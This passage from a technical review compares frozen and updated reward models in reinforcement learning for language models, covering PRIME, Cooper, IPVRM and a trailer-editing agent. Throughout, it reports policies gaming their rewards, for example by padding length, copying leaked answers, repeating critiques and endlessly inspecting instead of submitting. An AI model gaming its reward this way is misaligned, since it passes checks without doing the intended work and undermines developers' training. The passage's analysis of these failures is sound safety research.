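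This result conflicts with Intuitor's less than it seems to. Intuitor's frozen model scores whatever the policy writes, so the policy can raise its score by writing different text. With a precomputed majority answer, the policy earns the reward only by giving that answer. Freezing the majority answer stops the policy from gaming the reward by repeating an answer until it becomes the majority. Some targets are still wrong, but the policy can't make them worse.

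### A discriminator that follows the student

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared frozen and updated explicit reward models, with no outcome verifier in either run. They wanted a student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, whose answers they could read but whose token probabilities they couldn't. Their reward model, called a discriminator, gives each whole answer one score. They trained it to score the teacher's answers above the student's, while training the student to raise the scores of its own answers.

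In the run with a frozen discriminator, Ye and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch. They then trained the discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs, froze it and started reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. In the run with an updated discriminator, they trained the student and discriminator together for one warm-up epoch and then for two epochs of reinforcement learning, and they report no sign of reward hacking.

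This comparison largely rules out extra training as the reason the updated discriminator did better. With 200,000 prompts and batches of 256, one epoch is about 780 steps. The frozen discriminator had trained for two epochs, or about 1,560 steps, before reinforcement learning began. When the student started exploiting the frozen discriminator, the updated one had trained for only about 1,080 steps. The age of the training data explains the difference better than its quantity.

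Updating might have helped because the student's answers are always labeled as the losing examples, so the discriminator can learn to use any trait the student overdoes to tell it from the teacher. If the teacher's answers were longer than the student's at first, a frozen discriminator could keep rewarding length indefinitely, while an updated one would learn to penalize length once the student's answers became longer than the teacher's. PRIME doesn't have this safeguard, because a padded answer with the right result still counts as a positive example.

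The run with online updates may still have had some length problems. Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score "whose response length is within an acceptable range", a condition that would be unnecessary if length never drifted. Training the discriminator only on the student's latest answers may not be best either. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), also trains it on the student's past answers to stabilize the reward.

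### Cooper and the most dramatic collapse

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger failure of a frozen reward model. The paper's explicit reward model reads the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution, then estimates whether the solution is correct. Before reinforcement learning, it judged 89.4% of prepared maths solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for a rule-based verifier that often rejected right answers in unusual formats.

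They trained two small policies on 10,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 as published, 54.6 recalculated | 38.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 as published, 29.2 recalculated | 24.8 |
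| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The five scores listed for the frozen Qwen run have a mean of 29.2%, which doesn't match the published average. The paper describes the drop as a 16% relative decrease, but the published averages differ by 16 percentage points, a relative decrease of 29%. Using the recalculated averages, the drop is about 25 points, almost half of the policy's original accuracy.

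Unlike PRIME's frozen run, this run meets even the strict definition of overoptimization. Around step 120, the reward on training problems jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%. In the run with the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Hong and colleagues infer from these curves that the policy had found exploits, but their analysis doesn't describe what the policy wrote.

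The updated run used a rule-based verifier, which the frozen run lacked. At each step, the verifier selects one of the policy's correct answers as a positive example. Another language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, the verifier checks the rewrite, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. The update therefore gives the reward model new correctness labels as well as recent text. Training on the verifier alone also avoided the collapse and scored only about half a point lower than Cooper on each model. PRIME's frozen run kept the verifier's reward, which may partly explain why it had no comparable collapse.

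Cooper's updates also never use the policy's own wrong answers, so they can't directly lower the score of an exploit that appears only in those answers. But the two answers in a pair may share much of their wording, which would teach the reward model to pay less attention to wording and more to the result. Developers could create such pairs before reinforcement learning and then freeze the reward model, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this. The reward model's accuracy on the prepared solutions stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates, so it didn't become better at judging solutions in general.

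### Poor feedback and late repairs

A frozen scorer can also slow a policy's learning even when the policy doesn't exploit it. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning about each step of a solution. On an artificial task with known step labels, a policy with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 training steps, while training the two together produced consistent gains. The paper attributes the delay to inaccurate feedback from the frozen verifier. Since that feedback was poor from the start, a better frozen verifier might have helped as much as updating this one.

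Updates to the reward model may also come too late. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), researchers retrained explicit reward models between rounds of reinforcement learning rather than during them. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, though with diminishing gains. Restarting each round from the base policy was reliable, but policies initialized in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even after their reward models had improved.

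Outside language models, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents in environments whose observed reward included a bonus for unwanted behaviour. It froze a reward model so that the model wouldn't learn the bonus too. The frozen model was enough on its own to prevent gaming where it already captured the true reward, but the agents exploited it where it didn't.

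## Can a policy still game a reward model that is updated?

A policy can still game a reward model that developers keep updating, because each update corrects only the errors that show up in verdicts on recent answers. Researchers have measured some of the errors that remain, mostly with rewards other than log ratios. Others follow from how the update works, but no experiment described here has tested them. In one experiment with a log-ratio reward, careless updating did more harm than freezing the reward model.

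### Errors that the verdicts don't reveal

PRIME's update compares an answer's total reward with the verdict on that answer. Suppose the policy starts every solution with a stock phrase that scores 1 too high, while the remaining tokens together score 1 too low. The totals are right, so comparing them with the verdicts does not correct either score. But an equally good answer without the phrase earns 1 less if the other tokens keep their scores. Keeping the phrase therefore earns more reward until the policy has written enough answers without it for the update to correct their totals. This argument follows from the loss, but Cui and colleagues did not test it.

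The verifier's verdicts can also be wrong, and updating then teaches the reward model those mistakes. Following other recent work, Cui and colleagues treat an exact match with the known answer as an "unhackable" reward, but they also warn that rewarding only the final result may encourage solutions that reach right answers through bad reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls such a check underspecified, because a policy can pass it by copying an answer that has leaked into the prompt. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) adds that guessing can also earn the reward when a question has very few possible answers. On two datasets, its policies learned loopholes of these kinds, and their accuracy in training diverged from their accuracy on test problems.

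PRIME keeps a question when the policy gets one, two or three of its four answers right, so it would keep many questions that the policy only guesses at. Random guessing on four-option questions would produce such a result about 68% of the time. Lucky and unlucky guesses look alike, so their effects on the reward model should mostly cancel. But copying a leaked answer succeeds every time, so the reward model would learn to reward it. The reward model would also learn to penalize unusual formats if the verifier rejects right answers written in them, as the rule-based verifier in the Cooper experiments often did.

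### Training on prefixes instead of totals

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao and colleagues trace misplaced credit to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total for a finished answer, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of prefixes, which are the unfinished answers along the way. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) keeps the log ratio but gives each prefix its own score:

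v_t = (β/t) · Σ log( π_φ(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i) )

The sum runs over the first t tokens. The loss compares every prefix score with the verdict on the finished answer:

L = −(1/T) · Σ [ l · log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − l) · log( 1 − σ(v_t + m) ) ]

Here l is the verdict, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and m is a margin, which Gao and colleagues set to 5. The loss pushes prefixes of right answers above m and prefixes of wrong answers below −m.

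The final verdict given to an early prefix is a noisy sample of the policy's chance of success from there. Averaging the verdicts over many of the policy's continuations from the same prefix would estimate that chance. A single verdict doesn't imply that every step so far is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this noise, noting that an answer that contains an early mistake but later recovers counts as right from the first token.

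The new loss can differ between reward models that have the same loss under PRIME. In the earlier example, where both reward models assigned a total of 1.2, the new loss (with no margin) is 0.55 for the model that spread the credit evenly and 0.66 for the one that put it all on the last token.

Dividing by t means that padding with the same average score leaves a prefix's score unchanged, whereas it would increase a total. But the policy's reward at each token is the change in the undivided sum, which is again β times that token's log ratio. Gao and colleagues then subtract the average token score across all answers to the problem. As with PRIME's per-token baseline, the policy can still gain by adding text that scores above that average. Their tables don't report answer lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

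Static reward models were tested in two ways. The first test used ProcessBench, a benchmark that measures how well a reward model finds the step where a written solution goes wrong. Its F1 score, out of 100, falls when a model misses errors or reports errors in correct solutions. In the second test, the reward model picked one of 4, 16 or 64 finished answers to each maths problem.

| Base model | Implicit PRM, ProcessBench F1 | IPVRM, ProcessBench F1 | Implicit PRM, accuracy of picks (%) | IPVRM, accuracy of picks (%) |
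|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

On Qwen3-8B the two methods nearly tie at choosing among finished answers, the task the older loss trains for. IPVRM's advantage is in finding errors. Part of that advantage may come from generalizing better to a new format, since ProcessBench solutions look different from the training answers. The size of the advantage also depends on the scoring rule. The table scores each step by its own tokens, but if a step's score includes everything before it, as in the original implicit PRM evaluation, the gap on Qwen3-0.6B shrinks to 23.8 against 32.1.

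These results may also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw no improvement from adding step labels. They measured how well a reward model chose among finished answers, and IPVRM's gains on that task are small too.

Even with the new loss, a single token's score barely predicts whether an answer will succeed. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, added each of the five most likely next tokens in turn, and let the policy finish. Across 2,500 continuations, the correlation between the token's score and the final verdict was only 0.02. They expected this, because one token rarely decides whether a long solution succeeds. The value of the whole prefix predicted the verdict better, with an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

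### Late corrections and forgotten ones

PRIME scores each batch before training the reward model on it, so a new exploit is rewarded at least once. This delay of one update made little difference in Cui and colleagues' experiments, but a rare exploit can last longer. PRIME samples at most 1,024 answers per step, so a phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand gets about one correction per step.

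*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured a slower version of this lag with explicit reward models. Over four rounds of retraining, it compared the reward model's scores with those of a larger "gold" reward model. In every round, the two sets of scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every design tested.

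An updated reward model may also be accurate only for the policy it trained alongside. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by McKinney and others that reward functions learned online can fail to train new policies from scratch. Its own repaired rewards mostly avoided this failure, but in a glucose-monitoring environment, a new policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair had taken. Anyone reusing PRIME's final reward model for another policy would need to check for the same problem.

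Training only on recent answers could also make a reward model forget an exploit that the policy no longer uses, which would let the policy return to it. The iterated study gives indirect evidence from a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. It compared reward models trained on the newest round of data, on all rounds, and on a sample from all rounds the size of a single round. Training on all rounds worked best, but those reward models also had more data. The equal-sized sample did only slightly better than the newest round alone, so forgetting probably explains little of the advantage of using all rounds. PRIME may forget even less, because it keeps updating the same reward model, whereas the study trained a new one each round.

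Like some of these runs, however, PRIME never resets the policy, which is riskier. When the researchers carried the policy over between rounds, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to the policy's answers having become less varied. Each round lasted 6,000 steps. PRIME updates its reward model far more often, so it could correct a problem before it becomes this severe.

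### When updating makes the reward model worse

A reward model learns to tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is trained on both. When nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, the model can reduce its loss by raising or lowering all token scores together. Cui and colleagues say they filter problems partly to balance the reward model's training data, but their filter still lets through problems with three right answers and one wrong, or the reverse.

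Gao and colleagues add two corrections to the loss. Let μ be the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are right. The "adaptive difficulty boundary" adds log( μ/(1 − μ) ) to each prefix score inside the loss, so that, leaving the margin aside, a score of zero predicts the problem's average success rate instead of 50%. If three out of four answers are right, the shift is 1.10 and a score of zero predicts 75%. "Dynamic loss weighting" multiplies the loss by 1 − μ for right answers and by μ for wrong ones. Here, the three right answers get a weight of 0.25 each and the wrong one gets 0.75, so the right and wrong answers have the same total weight.

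They tested these corrections by training Llama-3.2-1B policies with a frozen IPVRM and with four versions updated online: one with neither correction, one with each correction alone, and one with both. With neither correction, the reward model's accuracy soon fell toward chance, and the policy did worse than the one trained with the frozen reward model. Either correction alone stabilized training, and using both gave the best results.

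This experiment is directly relevant to PRIME's claim because it compares frozen and updated log-ratio rewards during reinforcement learning. It supports balanced updating and contradicts the idea that any updating is better than none. It doesn't show that the policy exploited either reward model, because a reward model near chance assigns credit almost at random, which would hurt a policy even if the policy never learned to exploit it.

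The Llama policy's low accuracy probably made the imbalance severe. In a related set of runs, it answered about 8% of training problems correctly. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 512 problems and aimed to keep 256 problems that had both right and wrong answers. At 8% accuracy, at most about 140 would have both, so many of the rest probably had only wrong answers. The reward model's learning rate was also more than three times the policy's, compared with twice in PRIME, which may have sped up the collapse. The results are curves from single runs.

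The Qwen3-0.6B results show no such collapse. With the original implicit PRM and unbalanced updates, the policy averaged 14.7% on maths benchmarks. Switching to the prefix loss raised this to 15.4%, and also balancing the updates raised it to 16.7%. Balancing therefore contributed more than the new loss did, though this comparison did not include a frozen reward model.

### PRIME, SPRO and GRPO compared

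Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PRIME and with SPRO, a method from *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025). SPRO has no separate process reward model. It adds up process rewards along each answer and, at each step, compares the running total with those of other answers at the same step. PRIME instead normalizes process rewards from all steps together.

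Two further methods used rewards from IPVRM. The first was GRPO with added token-level advantages, and the second was DistRL, which also adjusts the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy didn't generate. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
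| None (starting model) | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| SPRO | 15.3 | 35.3 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat outcome-only training on both Qwen models but not on either Llama model. On Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 9.2%, slightly below the starting model.

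A policy can score poorly without having gamed its reward. Gao and colleagues don't report the implicit reward for their PRIME runs, so we can't tell whether that reward rose while accuracy stalled. Badly assigned credit or a reward model that had become inaccurate could also have held the policy back. The result could also be due to chance, because each method had only one run and outcome-only training improved Llama-3.2-3B by only half a point.

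Gao and colleagues report both reward and verifier accuracy for IPVRM. On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL achieved a higher average reward per token than GRPO (−0.140 against −0.181) and slightly higher verifier accuracy during training (23.5% against 23.0%). The other three models showed the same pattern. These results are consistent with the policy not exploiting the reward, although the differences are small.

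The choice of reference model mattered more here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. For DistRL's extra updates, using the policy that generated the current batch as the reference gave 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 15.2% for a frozen reference. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.8%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy estimates. A moving reference also removes the policy's incentive to go past π_φ, as derived earlier, so it may have reduced exploitation. The extra updates cover only tokens with at least a 10% probability under the policy, which excludes the rare tokens whose log ratios are least reliable.

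The SPRO paper says that its method mitigates reward hacking and cites the policy's higher entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over more tokens. This is weak evidence, because a policy can vary its wording and still exploit a reward, for example by adding a different kind of padding to each answer.

### Tasks without a verifier

Essays and open conversations have no automatic verifier, so the fresh verdicts for each update have to come from people or another model. Gao and colleagues therefore limit their claims to maths, code and similar tasks, and say other tasks would need a frozen reward model or costly human feedback.

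If the verdicts come from a model acting as a judge, the policy may learn to exploit that judge, and each update would copy the judge's errors into the reward. This is untested for PRIME, but policies do exploit judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, using a process reward for similarity to human critiques. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark performance fell.

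The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant critiques. Late in a longer run, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its answers became excessively long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check first for repeated arguments. This fixes one known exploit, but an automatic update would need some other source of labels to discover that exploit.

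### Fading out the process reward

Developers can also remove a process reward before the policy learns to exploit it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with a reward from a judge model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can process images, to edit film trailers with software tools. The 716 training tasks were of four types: selecting shots (Content Selection), ordering them (Narrative Sequencing), trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut).

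Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each of the agent's turns three times, giving −1, 0 or 1 each time. A separate grader scored the final result, using fixed rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro or both, depending on the task. For each turn, the advantage was

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

where both parts measure how the agent did compared with its other attempts at the same task. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30, following

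λ = 0.5 · ( 1 − (u − 20)/10 )³

where u is the number of the update. The drop is steep at first, with λ at 0.36 by update 21 and 0.06 by update 25.

The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for 81 tasks based on films that weren't in the training set. The agent attempted each task four times. An attempt counts as cut off if the agent reached its limit on turns or text.

| Process reward | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
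|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| None (outcome reward only) | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Faded out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence and often never submitted a result. The judge's instructions may have encouraged this, since the agent could earn a point for another inspection that found useful new information but none for routine file operations such as saving its work.

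Fading out the process reward avoided most of this damage and kept some of the benefit. The gain was largest on Fine Cut, where the score was 0.293, up from 0.201 with outcome-only training. The average across the other three task types was almost the same, at 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with outcome-only training. Fading improved Narrative Sequencing but slightly lowered the scores for Content Selection and Rough Cut.

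Zhao and colleagues changed only the weight and never retrained the judge, so their result shows that developers can limit this kind of exploitation without updating the reward model. But they chose when to fade out the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they trained each method only once. Fading also requires a reliable outcome reward for the later updates. PRIME has one for maths and code, where fading out the implicit reward would leave the policy with the same incentives as outcome-only training. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test their schedule on a log-ratio reward like PRIME's.
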